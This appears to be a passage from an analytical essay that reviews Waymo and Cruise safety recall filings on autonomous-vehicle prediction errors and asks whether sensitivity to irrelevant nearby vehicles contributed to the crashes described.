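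Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup truck being towed backwards, at an angle, through Phoenix in December 2023. The pickup stuck out into the lane beside the tow truck. A Waymo car approaching from behind predicted the pickup's motion wrongly and struck it, and a second Waymo car did the same a few minutes later. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. A random sensor fault is an unlikely explanation, because two cars with the same software made the same mistake within minutes.

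In the other two filings, braking was the problem. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes an AV that was turning left across oncoming traffic in June 2022. A car was approaching at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The AV predicted that the car would turn right, into the AV's path. Its reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a head-on collision, and the AV stopped in the junction. The other car went straight on and hit the AV's rear right side.

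The fallback worked as Cruise had designed it, but it relied on a wrong forecast. The forecast was still reasonable, since the other car was in the turning lane, and the police report found its driver most at fault. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. It still updated the software and said the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the crash.

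Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers unexpected braking when vehicles or cyclists suddenly came up close behind the AV. The possible reasons it lists are a wrong prediction of the follower's path, less precise sensing at short range, and a mistaken response to something ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between 2021 and 2023 that might be related, but didn't report how many involved a wrong prediction. It disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to close the investigation.

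None of the four filings lists sensitivity to irrelevant vehicles as the cause. Waymo's filing and Cruise's filing on the left turn describe the circumstances but mark the cause as "not reported". The bus crash has the most detailed explanation, which resembles the problem in the deletion tests in one respect. The forecast for the visible rear section of the bus depended too heavily on the front section, whose motion the software could only guess. The fault was in that guess, and because the front of a bus does influence the rear, ignoring the front section would have been a poor remedy.

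The towed pickup is a similar case. Its path depended almost entirely on the tow truck, so a predictor trained to give less weight to neighbouring vehicles might have forecast it even less accurately.

The filings are only weak evidence that sensitivity to irrelevant vehicles doesn't cause crashes. The companies wrote them, they cover only faults that led to a recall, and they mostly describe what the car did wrong without explaining which part of the input caused the error. An investigator watching a video of the crash would not notice that a parked car on the far side of the junction had influenced the prediction. The company could check by deleting that car from the logged input and rerunning the same software, but none of the four filings mentions such a test.
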